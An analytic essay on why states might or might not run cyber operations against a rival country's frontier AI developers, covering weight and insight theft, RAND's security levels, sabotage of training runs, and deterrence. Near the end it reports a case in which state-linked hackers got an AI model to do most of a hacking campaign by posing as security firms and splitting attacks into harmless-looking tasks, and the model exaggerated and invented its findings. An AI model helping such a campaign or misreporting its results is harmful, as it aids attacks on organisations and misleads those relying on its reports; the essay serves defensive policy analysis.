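# Why a state might or might not use cyber operations against a rival country's AI company

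## Stating the question: the developer, the operation and the state

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Most of the best-known ones are American. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) lists the six member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry safety body Meserole directs: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. China has its own developers. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), public reports suggest that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek competed with leading American ones on several tests while using about a tenth of the computing power. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), counted a model as frontier if it matched or beat the most advanced models at the time of its development,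 so a company that stops improving its models can drop out of the category.

A cyber operation uses access to computers to collect information from someone else's systems or interfere with them. States run such operations against ministries, armies, power grids and companies. Whether a state would target a foreign AI developer depends on its motives as well as its skill, and the motives of China, the United States, Russia, Iran and Israel differ a good deal.

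### What the developer holds

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The files run to terabytes and hold the result of nearly everything the company spent on developing the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture (its layout before training), which may be possible to infer from the weights, and chips to run the model. The developer then has little way to see what the thief does with the copy. The US telecommunications agency NTIA likewise says that models people run themselves are harder to monitor than models available only through the developer's service.

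Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how used to build and train models. Some improve training, such as a better architecture or a cleaner way of preparing data. Others improve a trained model or make it cheaper to run. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that some of the most important insights could leak in casual talk at a party. A state that steals weights has a working model at once. It needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen insight, but that insight may then improve every model it trains.

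An unreleased model is one that the developer has trained but not yet offered to the public. Besides its weights, it contains information about the company's capabilities that outsiders do not have. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, which suggests why a government would care about such information. In a joint statement reported in the same article, the NSA and other US officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread.

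The other three assets are common to all large cloud companies. Customer data is the questions, documents and code that users, some of whom work for governments, send to the model. Computing capacity is the data centres and their chips, which a foreign state could disable or perhaps use for itself, but could not copy. The service is the running system through which customers reach the models, and it has to stay online for the company to be useful to them.

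### Four kinds of operation

The clearest way to sort operations is by their effect on the company, because the same access can serve several ends.

Espionage is the secret collection of information, including the theft of model weights or insights. In Operation Aurora, intruders compromised the trade secrets of Google and other leading American companies. The victim loses exclusive possession of the information, but its systems keep working and it may never notice.

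Disruption stops or damages a company's systems for a time, and the company can tell that it has happened. NotPetya, malicious software that wiped computers at many organisations in 2017, caused damage that RAND puts at more than $10 billion in total.

Sabotage damages, corrupts or delays the development of a model, often covertly. The standard example is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant break down while the instruments showed normal operation. Similar sabotage at an AI company would make a training run produce a worse model than it should, while the staff looked for a bug they assumed was their own.

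Pre-positioning means gaining access now in order to disrupt or sabotage later. A state might secretly gain access to the systems that run a data centre and not use it until a war began. American spy agencies had plans in 2011 to place millions of "implants", physical and digital, in other people's systems, according to *Washington Post* reporting that RAND cites. Pre-positioning is the hardest kind of operation to recognise, because someone who finds an implant knows that an intruder got in but can only infer whether the intruder meant to spy or to sabotage.

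Aurora shows how easily an operation can move from one category to another. RAND also cites a 2010 *Wired* report that the Google intruders had the ability to alter source code. If the report is right, they could have gone from spying to sabotage without a second break-in.

### Attacking the company or using its product

Much of the public reporting about states and AI concerns states using a developer's product as a tool against third parties. Meserole told a US House subcommittee in June 2026, for example, that actors linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents in their cyber operations, from first reconnaissance to data theft. An analyst can infer very little from such cases about whether the same state wants to harm the developer. If anything, they suggest that it doesn't, since an intelligence service that relies on a product has some reason to keep it running.

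Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, resembles both ordinary use and theft when it happens without the developer's permission. The distiller queries the model much as a customer would, but obtains the developer's own capability without the safeguards, as Meserole points out. RAND lists distillation among the ways to steal a model. The NSA, the FBI and the US cyber agency CISA have warned that six China-based AI firms used it on a large scale against Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

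Such distillation is targeting, even if nobody broke in. But the agencies accuse firms, and an accusation against a Chinese firm is not by itself evidence of an operation by the Chinese state. In judging state motives, distillation matters mostly as a cheaper or safer substitute for an attack.

### Grades of attacker and grades of protection

The field has a common vocabulary for the skill and resources behind an attack, which RAND drew up in 2024 after interviewing some thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND defined five operational capacity levels (OC1 to OC5) for attackers and five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for the protection of model weights, with each security level matched to a grade of attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard, takes its name and terms from this vocabulary.

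| Attacker | Roughly comparable to | Who runs such operations | Matching protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 likely thwarts them |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 likely thwarts most |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 likely thwarts them |
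| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 likely thwarts most |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most |

RAND's OC grades describe operations, and a state can run operations of every grade, so labelling China "OC5" doesn't settle which grade a developer would face. By RAND's definitions, the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. An assessor therefore has to ask whether a particular developer matters enough to a particular state to be the target of one of that handful, which depends on the state's motives. The budget attached to a grade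 can also overstate what a state would spend on one more operation, because reusing tools and infrastructure it has already built costs far less than developing them.

RAND's scales cover only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not attacks that corrupt a model or take it offline. Weights should be hard to steal from a company at SL4, but its level doesn't indicate how well its service would survive a disruptive attack or whether its staff would notice a tampered training run.

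A company can also protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights and give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. The *Financial Times* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below level 3, a claim that Daily Sabah carried and Reuters could not verify. The claim's meaning depends on which asset it refers to.

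The scale is also least reliable at the upper levels, which deal with attacks by states. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

When RAND scored how likely each grade of attacker is to succeed with a given method, it included the attacker's willingness to go ahead "when necessary to steal model weights". That is sensible for planning a defence, but someone assessing motive needs to find out whether the willingness exists, and cannot take it from those scores.

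### Why the bare question has no answer

If two analysts are asked "Would state X attack a frontier AI developer?", one can answer yes and the other no, and both can be right, because the first is thinking of secretly copying a research document and the second of shutting down a data centre.

The answer depends first on which developer the state would target. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal them. RAND leaves these open-weight models out of its analysis for that reason. A state could still target such a developer's unpublished techniques, customer data and service.

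The same motive can give a state reason to use one kind of cyber operation and avoid another. A state that is trying to catch up in AI partly by spying on a foreign developer needs that developer to keep producing things worth stealing. If it launched a conspicuous attack, it could lose both the source and its access. A state that fears what the developer is about to build might instead want to delay that work, since stealing a copy of last year's model would not ease its fear.

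The state's choice also depends on whether the two countries are at peace, in a crisis or at war. In peacetime, openly disrupting a foreign company risks retaliation for a gain the attacker may not badly need. In a crisis, when both governments think fighting is possible, the other side could interpret the same act as the start of a war. Once a war has started, much of the retaliation and escalation the attacker would have risked is already happening, and if the enemy's forces depend on the developer's models, the company begins to look like any other military supplier. A state that wants the option of disrupting the company in wartime may have to secure its access in peacetime, so it can be correct to forecast that a government will pre-position now but not disrupt anything yet.

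One answerable version of the question is whether state X, in peacetime and within the next year, would use its own intelligence services to steal the weights of company Y's unreleased model. People can disagree about that and bring evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues frame the defender's problem in the same conditional way, asking what it would take to protect a specific insight against a specific grade of attacker.

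### Five questions for every state

The same five questions go to each state, in the same order and with the same standard of proof.

1. What does it want from foreign AI, or fear in it? Wanting a capability points towards copying it. Fear of a rival's capability points towards slowing it down, and one government can have both motives at once.
2. Which operation would serve that aim? The answer has to name an asset and an effect. A state that lacks the chips to run a large model, for example, gains much less from the weights than one that has them.
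3. What substitute does it have? Distillation, an open-weight model, a paid account or a well-placed recruit might do the job. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted put human sources at the top of their list of threats to insights, above any purely technical route.
4. What would it lose? Retaliation and lost trade are the obvious costs. There is a professional one too: as RAND notes, using a rare software flaw against one target risks exposing it and spoiling it for other operations.
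5. What has it done before, to whom, and how sure is the attribution, meaning the judgement of who carried the operation out? Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A clean public record is therefore weak evidence of restraint. It is no evidence at all of a secret campaign.

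## Listing what a state could gain

A state could gain eight things from an operation against a frontier AI developer: a capable model without its safeguards, early use of an unreleased model, faster AI research of its own, algorithmic insights, discoveries made with the developer's models, knowledge of a rival's progress, intelligence on the developer's customers, and delay or economic harm to the rival. Each is worth only what it adds to what the state can already get, so the same model weights may be valuable to one government and nearly useless to another.

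Governments can also misjudge what they would gain. Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, expected states to target AI companies for military advantage and commercially valuable know-how. They put most weight on perception, since a government that believes a capability is strategic may go after it even if the belief is wrong. An assessor therefore has to estimate both what an operation would yield and what the government thinks it would yield.

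### A capable model without its safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and they monitor their services for misuse. Someone who has the weights can train away the refusals and run the model unmonitored. Dave Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which he calls hastily written, gives mass surveillance and weapons development as examples of what a thief might use the model for.

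According to *New York Times* reporting cited by Defense One (2026), the NSA is experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Intelligence agencies in those four countries would presumably like the same help against American networks. They could try to get it through disguised accounts, but the developer might notice and close the accounts.

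Nobody outside the state can switch off its stolen copy of a model. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration. If an agency of the developer's own government can lose access, a foreign government can hardly count on keeping it.

The size of this gain depends on which models the state can download for free. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so theft adds only the difference in capability between the stolen model and the best open-weight one. That difference hardly matters to a state that wants propaganda or routine translation, but it could matter a great deal to one looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software.

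### Early use, counted in months

The usual measure of that difference is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January on its index of general capability. That is equivalent to 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measurements suggest a longer lag for some work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

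Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions are secret, and concludes that public tests understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. The paper's data are imperfect, and part of the extra lag on private tests may come from faults at the outside companies that host open models for those tests.

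The lag allows a rough estimate of how much time a state would save by stealing a model. The figures are illustrative, and the one month allowed for getting the model to run is an assumption.

**Months gained = lag of the best substitute − time to put the stolen model to use**

An open-weight model of the same quality should appear four months after a model's release. A state that steals the model on release day and takes one month to install it therefore gains three months of use it would otherwise have lacked. Stealing the model three months before release raises the gain to six months. A shortage of chips reduces the gain. If the state can run the model for only a quarter of the work it wants to do, six months of use is worth as much as 1.5 months at full scale.

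| Illustrative case | Calculation | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen on the day of release | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| Stolen three months before release | (4 + 3) − 1 | 6 |
| The same, with chips for a quarter of the wanted use | 6 × ¼ | equivalent of 1.5 |
| Stolen three months after release | (4 − 3) − 1 | 0 |
| Stolen on the day of release, if the lag is seven months | 7 − 1 | 6 |

The date of the theft matters as much as the quality of the model. On these numbers, a state that steals a model three months after its release gains nothing it could not have had by waiting. If an ordinary paid account would meet the state's needs, the lag for a released model is zero and the state has no reason to steal it.

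The adjustment for chips is crude because it treats all use as equally valuable. A spy agency with a short list of targets might get most of what it wants from a small share of the use it would like, while a government that hoped to put the model in every ministry might get little from the same share.

### Faster research

Banerjee doubts that most thefts of model weights would be worthwhile. A thief who sold public access to the stolen model would have to compete on price with a developer that has more chips and lower costs, and Banerjee names Russia as a state that couldn't. He supposes that another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but questions whether they'd be worth that much when open-weight models are close behind. He also thinks the thief would learn little about building the next model, since the weights reveal little beyond the architecture.

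He makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. In his hypothetical example, OpenAI internally uses a future model that makes its research five times faster. A lagging country that stole the model could speed up its own research by the same factor, and would then find it far easier to overtake the leader.

The argument about money is strong when applied to selling a model publicly, but weaker for a state with large data centres of its own. But a government can benefit from a model without selling it, because its own ministries and firms can use it.

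Banerjee's claim that weights teach a thief so little is more doubtful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them, and a reader of Banerjee's post suggested that a thief might also work out some of the training data. The thief can also train other models on the stolen model's outputs without anyone limiting or monitoring the queries. Banerjee adds that an intruder who can take the weights has probably taken many of the company's secrets too. His claim applies only to a thief who takes nothing but the weights, and a competent intelligence service would probably take more.

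The argument depends mostly on the fivefold speed-up, which Banerjee offers as an example without any measurement to support it. At five times its normal speed, a state that had the stolen model for six months before an equal substitute appeared would do 30 months' worth of research, 24 more than it would have done anyway. But AI researchers spend part of their time waiting for experiments to run, and the stolen model wouldn't make the chips faster. If waiting takes up half of the state's research time, the speed-up applies only to the other half, and overall speed rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/5), or about 1.7 times normal. Six months then yield ten months' worth of research, four extra months instead of 24.

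Gaining four months may still make a theft worthwhile. Overtaking the developer looks harder, because the developer keeps its own copy of the model and goes on using it. With the stolen model alone, the thief can at best match the developer's research speed and stop falling further behind. To overtake, it would need more chips, better researchers or a developer that limited its own use of the model.

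### Algorithmic insights

Stolen insights can help a state build its next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of improving a model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. A state that had stolen the technique before it was published could have made every large language model it trained afterwards more useful, even though the theft itself would not have given it a working model.

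"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or nearly three, in a year. A state that stole a full year's worth of these improvements could therefore, in principle, train a model to the same performance with about a third of the computing power.

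DeepSeek, the usual example of such savings, reported spending $5.6 million on computing, but that figure covered only one final training run and not the research before it. Good ideas reduced the company's need for chips, but it still had a lot of them, and outside analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

Insights are also harder to contain than weights. Drawing on published work and 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an adversary could obtain insights. Many involve no hacking, so securing the code is not enough. Engineers across the company may need to know a technique to apply it, and rules that stop them from talking to each other slow the company's research.

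Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture that large language models are built on. The mechanism is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

The 44 routes are a measure of exposure, but the researchers did not try to estimate what any theft would be worth. A state that cannot use an insight itself might still sell it to one that can. Some insights lose their advantage within weeks because another laboratory finds the same thing, while others may keep it for years. The months-gained calculation also applies to stolen insights, with the expected wait for independent discovery or publication replacing the lag of open-weight models.

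The Soviet theft of American nuclear secrets in the 1940s gives some idea of what a state can gain by spying. Spies passed Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, including the design of the plutonium bomb, which came from two separate spies. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of that bomb. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which would mean that espionage saved two or three years. The historian Michael Gordin questions whether it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked and reworked what they received so laboriously, but he grants that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty.

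Spies succeeded in passing a compact design to Soviet physicists, and practical engineering knowledge too when they supplied enough pages of it. Judgement is much harder to steal, because experienced researchers seldom write down their sense of which experiments are worth running. The Soviet physicists could use the stolen papers because they were already very good at physics.

The design also helped the Soviet Union cope with a shortage of high-grade uranium ore, because the Western Allies had bought up most of the world's supply. The poorer Soviet ore was better suited to making plutonium than to uranium enrichment. An efficient training method could similarly help a country that is short of chips.

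The comparison with atomic espionage fails for model weights, because a copied model is the finished product, whereas a spy could smuggle out the plans for a bomb but not a working arsenal. And if AI progress comes mainly from bigger data centres and less from new ideas, spies have fewer useful secrets to steal than they had in 1945.

### Research results

A developer's models now produce discoveries that a state might want for their own sake. The NSA issued a warning about encryption on 2 December 2026, after AI companies told the US government of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

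The NSA did not name the discoveries. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on a newer kind of encryption. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* reports that an unreleased model developed the attack. But in *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times, a US official said the NSA's warning concerned something different.

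A method for breaking a code may fit in a short document, and a thief who has the document may not need the model that found the method or the chips to run that model. Someone could therefore steal the method from a company whose model weights were perfectly secure. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* warns that any code-breaking methods AI companies discover may be vulnerable to theft.

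How long such a result stays valuable depends on how many encrypted messages the thief has stored. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later, and upgrading encryption doesn't protect messages that have already been copied. A state with a large archive of intercepted messages could profit from the discovery years after everyone had changed their encryption, while a state without one would have to use it before its targets upgraded. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, has moved its own upgrade deadline from 2029 to 2027, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*.

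Governments also have a defensive reason to spy on a rival's AI company. If American agencies have learned of a weakness in encryption that another country relies on, that country would want to know before the agencies read its messages.

It is unclear how much there is to steal. The NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, but Matishak and Martin note that its guidance contains no claim that anyone has broken or weakened them. So the announcement gives foreign services a reason to look inside AI companies, but it is not evidence that any of them has done so.

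A state could also gain something similar but more ordinary by stealing lists of software flaws. The CyberWire reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had identified in the Firefox browser. That list would have helped any agency that wanted to break into computers running Firefox, though after Mozilla released the update it would have helped only against people who had not yet installed it.

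### Knowledge of the rival and its customers

A government might want to know what a rival's frontier AI developer has built and to follow its progress. It could learn from a few internal test results whether the rival was a year ahead or had stalled. Similarly, Ted Hall, a Manhattan Project physicist who spied for Moscow, told his Soviet contacts that their country should know the bomb existed and keep up with the work on it.

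A state gains from knowing how capable a rival company's models are when that knowledge would change a decision, such as how much to spend on data centres or whether to negotiate. It can benefit even if it lacks the chips to run the models. The gain is small for a released model, because anyone with an account can test it, and largest for models the developer has kept to itself. A government that learns its rival is far from a breakthrough also has less reason to consider preventive sabotage.

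A state could spy on an AI developer to learn about its customers rather than its AI. People send the developer information they would not publish, so access to one company could expose many of them. This would be useful if they include officials, weapons makers or dissidents whom the state already wants to watch. The NSA has experimented with Mythos, for example, and a log of those experiments might show which weaknesses in Chinese or Russian networks American analysts had found. The developer may hold no such log, however, if the agency runs the model on its own systems. If a state is interested in only one customer, breaking into that customer directly may be simpler.

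### Delay and economic harm

A state that delays a rival country's leading AI company gains only time, and the rival's other developers may erase most of that gain. Suppose an operation sets the leading American company back six months while a second American company is two months behind it. The second company takes the lead, so the United States loses only two months at the frontier. In general, the rival country loses the smaller of the delay and the gap to its next-best developer. Delay is therefore most useful when one project is far ahead of the rest or when a government has put all its work into a single project. The argument for preventive sabotage depends both on the rival having no close second developer and on the attacker being able to use the time, either to catch up or to prepare a defence.

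Economic harm is a weaker motive in peacetime. An outage would cost the developer revenue, but many of its customers would move to a competitor, quite possibly one from the same country. Publishing stolen weights would do more lasting damage, because the developer could no longer charge for exclusive access. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to try it because the developer could recognise its own model, and the thief would face diplomatic consequences once the theft became public. In wartime, an outage could also hamper any of the enemy's forces or arms makers that rely on the service.

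## Listing what would hold a state back

A state that stands to gain from an operation against a frontier AI developer may still decide against it. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye describes four mechanisms that lead states to hold back. A government may expect to face retaliation (punishment), to fail or gain little (denial), to damage something it relies on itself (entanglement), or to lose standing by breaking a rule that other states accept (norms). States also face practical problems, because sabotage is difficult to control and any operation may reveal access to a system that the state wanted to keep for another purpose.

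A bad consequence restrains a government only if the people deciding know and care about it. Nye points out that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may have quite different ideas of an acceptable risk.

### Punishment

An AI company can't impose sanctions, so punishment depends mostly on its government. Nye cites the analyst Martin Libicki's ranking of the options, which runs from diplomatic and economic measures through cyber operations to physical force and finally nuclear force. A government could also threaten to sabotage the attacker's AI projects, but it need not respond in kind. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the United States imposed sanctions on Russia and later charged six Russian military intelligence officers.

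The attacker also has to believe that the government would act on behalf of a private company. A government would find it hard to ignore a disabled data centre but might not respond to the theft of a file. Nye notes that some companies would rather accept the loss of their trade secrets than risk reprisals against their business. The threat is more believable if the government already depends on the developer, as the NSA may to some extent depend on Anthropic.

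The threat of punishment deters a state less when the victim can't be sure who attacked it, but the effect is smaller than people often assume. The victim's government can combine network traces with reports from its own spies. The attacker doesn't know how much the victim can prove, so it can't count on staying anonymous.

Convincing the public of who carried out an attack is harder. After North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures in 2014, American officials withheld much of their evidence, and many outside experts doubted that North Korea was responsible. A press leak then suggested that the United States had access to North Korean networks. Nye says the leak reduced the scepticism but exposed a sensitive source. A government with such a source inside a rival's intelligence service may let a theft go unpunished rather than expose the source.

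According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), investigators can no longer reliably tell who is behind an operation from the skill it shows, because individuals can now use AI to run campaigns that recently required a large team.

The threat of punishment deters a state only if it can still be punished further. A state already at war with the developer's country has fewer new penalties to fear, and a heavily sanctioned state has little trade left to lose. Michael Hayden, a former head of American intelligence whom Nye quotes, worried less about China attacking infrastructure than about weaker states "that have nothing to lose".

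Few governments are in that position. A state already under every sanction its rival can impose may still fear air strikes, or hope for sanctions relief that it would lose if a new attack were discovered. A state at war may also want to avoid provoking neutral countries. If the developer is in one of those countries, the state still has that reason not to attack it.

### Denial

Defences can deter even an unidentified attacker by making an operation harder or its result less valuable. Strong protection of the model weights makes theft slower and riskier. Spare computing capacity shortens an outage, and copies saved earlier in a training run let engineers restore the model to a point before someone tampered with it.

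Nye expects a major intelligence service with enough time to get through most defences, so denial works better against criminals and weaker states. Denial can still affect which operation a capable state chooses. Backups reduce what a state gains from disruption or sabotage but not from theft, because restoring a developer's files does not remove the thief's copy. A company that invests mainly in keeping its service online may therefore leave a foreign state with just as much reason to spy on it.

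### Why sabotage is harder than theft

A state that doesn't fear retaliation might still avoid sabotage because it expects the operation to go wrong. Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), argues that cyber operations normally do, because the attacker has to find a weakness in a system that someone else designed, exploit it in secret, and keep control long enough to have the intended effect.

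Maschmeyer identifies three things an attacker wants: speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of the operation to its effect. Intensity covers how severe the effect is and how many systems it reaches. Control is the attacker's command of the system and of the consequences. Improving one tends to worsen the others. Working faster leaves less time to study the target, which leads to mistakes. Reaching more systems makes it more likely that a victim will notice. Gaining more control takes more preparation and often means a smaller effect.

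He tested the argument on five disruptive operations against Ukraine, all of which he attributes to groups sponsored by Russia.

| Operation | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election interference, 2014 | 3 months | Ukraine repaired the damage within 20 hours, and the election was unaffected |
| First attack on the power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Disruption ended within 6 hours |
| Second attack on the power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Disruption ended within 75 minutes |
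| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Spread out of control and cut Ukraine's GDP by about 0.5% |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Hit about 200 targets, most of them in Russia |

NotPetya did far more damage than the other four operations, but its makers seem to have underestimated how far it would spread. They spent twice as long on BadRabbit and limited its spread, but it achieved almost nothing. Stuxnet was both precise and destructive, but it took about five years to develop.

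An operation that slow would be hard to use against an AI developer. The Iranian plant used the same kind of centrifuge for years, whereas a developer keeps changing its code and hardware, and may finish a training run before the saboteur is ready. The damage would also be hard to control. The saboteur has to make the model significantly worse without the staff tracing the problem to an intruder, and even the company's own engineers can't always predict how a change will affect training. If the damage is too obvious, they will go back to an earlier copy of the model.

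Maschmeyer deliberately excludes collecting information from his theory, so applying it to theft is an inference. A thief faces some of the same trade-offs, since copying terabytes quickly is conspicuous and copying them slowly gives the company more time to notice. But the thief doesn't need to predict how interference will affect a training run. Half a set of research documents is still useful, and the thief keeps the files even if the company discovers the theft a month later. The same team of hackers should therefore have a better chance of stealing from a developer than of secretly sabotaging it.

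An open outage falls somewhere between. The attacker doesn't need to hide the effect, but the company will start repairing it at once.

Other analysts dispute how firm these limits are. Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's low estimate of the usefulness of cyber operations leaves out several key factors. In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) argued that such operations tend to be less effective the more important and urgent the goal is. An article in War on the Rocks attributes the slowness of US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, to an organisation built around patience rather than to technical necessity. If so, a government could remove some of the delay by reorganising.

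AI may remove some more of these obstacles. Anthropic describes a group, apparently working for Russian intelligence, whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. This saves a lot of work on tools, but a saboteur would still have to work out how an unfamiliar training run will respond to interference, which is probably the harder problem.

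Maschmeyer also makes an exception for nuclear-armed rivals that expect an eventual military confrontation, such as the United States and China. They may accept a poor chance of success because open force is so dangerous, and the side that believes it is losing is especially likely to take the risk. A government convinced that its rival is about to gain a decisive AI capability might reason the same way.

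### The cost of losing access

If sabotage reveals a state's intrusion into a developer's network, the state also loses the research it would have read there later.

A rough calculation shows how large that cost can be. Suppose the company has the same chance of discovering the intruder each month, and sabotage is certain to expose the access. Dividing one by the monthly chance of discovery gives the average time the access would otherwise last. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if:

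**Gain from sabotage > monthly value of the intelligence ÷ monthly chance of discovery**

If the chance of discovery is 10% a month, the access lasts ten months on average, so the sabotage has to be worth more than ten months of intelligence. At 2% a month, the threshold rises to 50 months. These figures are illustrative, but a state probably has the most reason not to use its best-hidden access for sabotage.

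A state gives up very little by using its access for a destructive attack if it would soon lose that access anyway, because the company is close to finding the intruder or plans to replace the system. The start of a war can also give the state reason to attack if it makes a sudden outage worth more than further reports on the company's research.

Exposure can also damage operations elsewhere. In a *Lawfare* summary of his argument, Maschmeyer writes that a victim who discovers an operation can revoke stolen credentials, patch the weakness and remove the malware. The victim can also publish the attacker's code. Nye notes that this punishes the attackers without the victim having to identify them, because everyone who installs the resulting fix, perhaps including a foreign ministry, blocks the same route of attack.

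A discovered break-in would probably also lead the developer to tighten its security, and its competitors might do the same. This matters most to a state that plans further break-ins, and may matter little to one that wants only a particular model. A state that expects security to improve anyway has a reason to steal early.

### Entanglement and the attacker as customer

A state may hold back because an attack would hurt it too. In Nye's example from 2009, the Chinese army urged its government to sell dollar holdings to punish the United States for arms sales to Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out that this would be very costly for China, and the government sided with the bank. With an AI company, the shared interest could be investment, trade in chips, firms that use the company's models, or the state's own use of them.

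Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It named the group GTG-1002 and judged it to be Chinese state-sponsored, though the report does not explain the evidence for that judgement.

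The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and divided the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* reports that some outside researchers questioned how effective the campaign was.

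GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic was not one of its reported targets. If another part of the Chinese state had taken Claude offline, it would have interrupted the group's work, but that would not necessarily protect Anthropic from such an attack.

The benefit of using Claude may be easy to replace. Anthropic banned the group's accounts during a ten-day investigation and banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, so a state using Claude this way has to expect interruptions. Just Security points out that Anthropic could cut the group off only because Claude is proprietary, and expects hackers to turn to open models as those improve. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that none of the government surveillance cases Anthropic disclosed that September involved its most powerful models. A state that can manage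 with a weaker model has less to lose if the developer's service disappears.

Using a rival's AI service also exposes the user's activity to the company that runs it. Anthropic could see whom GTG-1002 was attacking, and it informed the authorities. A careful intelligence agency would keep its most sensitive work off such a service, and would then have less reason to spare the company from attack. The hackers who do rely on the service may have no say in whether their government attacks the company.

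Nye argues that shared interests can make conflict less likely without ruling it out. Critics usually object that trade did not prevent the First World War, but he replies that the leaders of 1914 expected a short, limited war. He also observes that the American embargo on Japan helped bring about the attack on Pearl Harbor, because Japanese leaders feared it would strangle Japan. Cutting a rival off from chips and AI services might similarly remove some of its reasons not to attack the suppliers.

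### Why states tolerate spying more than destruction

Most governments that can spy on each other do, so they have little interest in a rule against espionage that would condemn their own agencies, especially since espionage leaves the victim's systems working. A ban on cyber tools would be almost impossible to verify because, as Nye explains, the same program can be legitimate or malicious depending on how someone uses it. He thinks putting certain targets off limits is more realistic.

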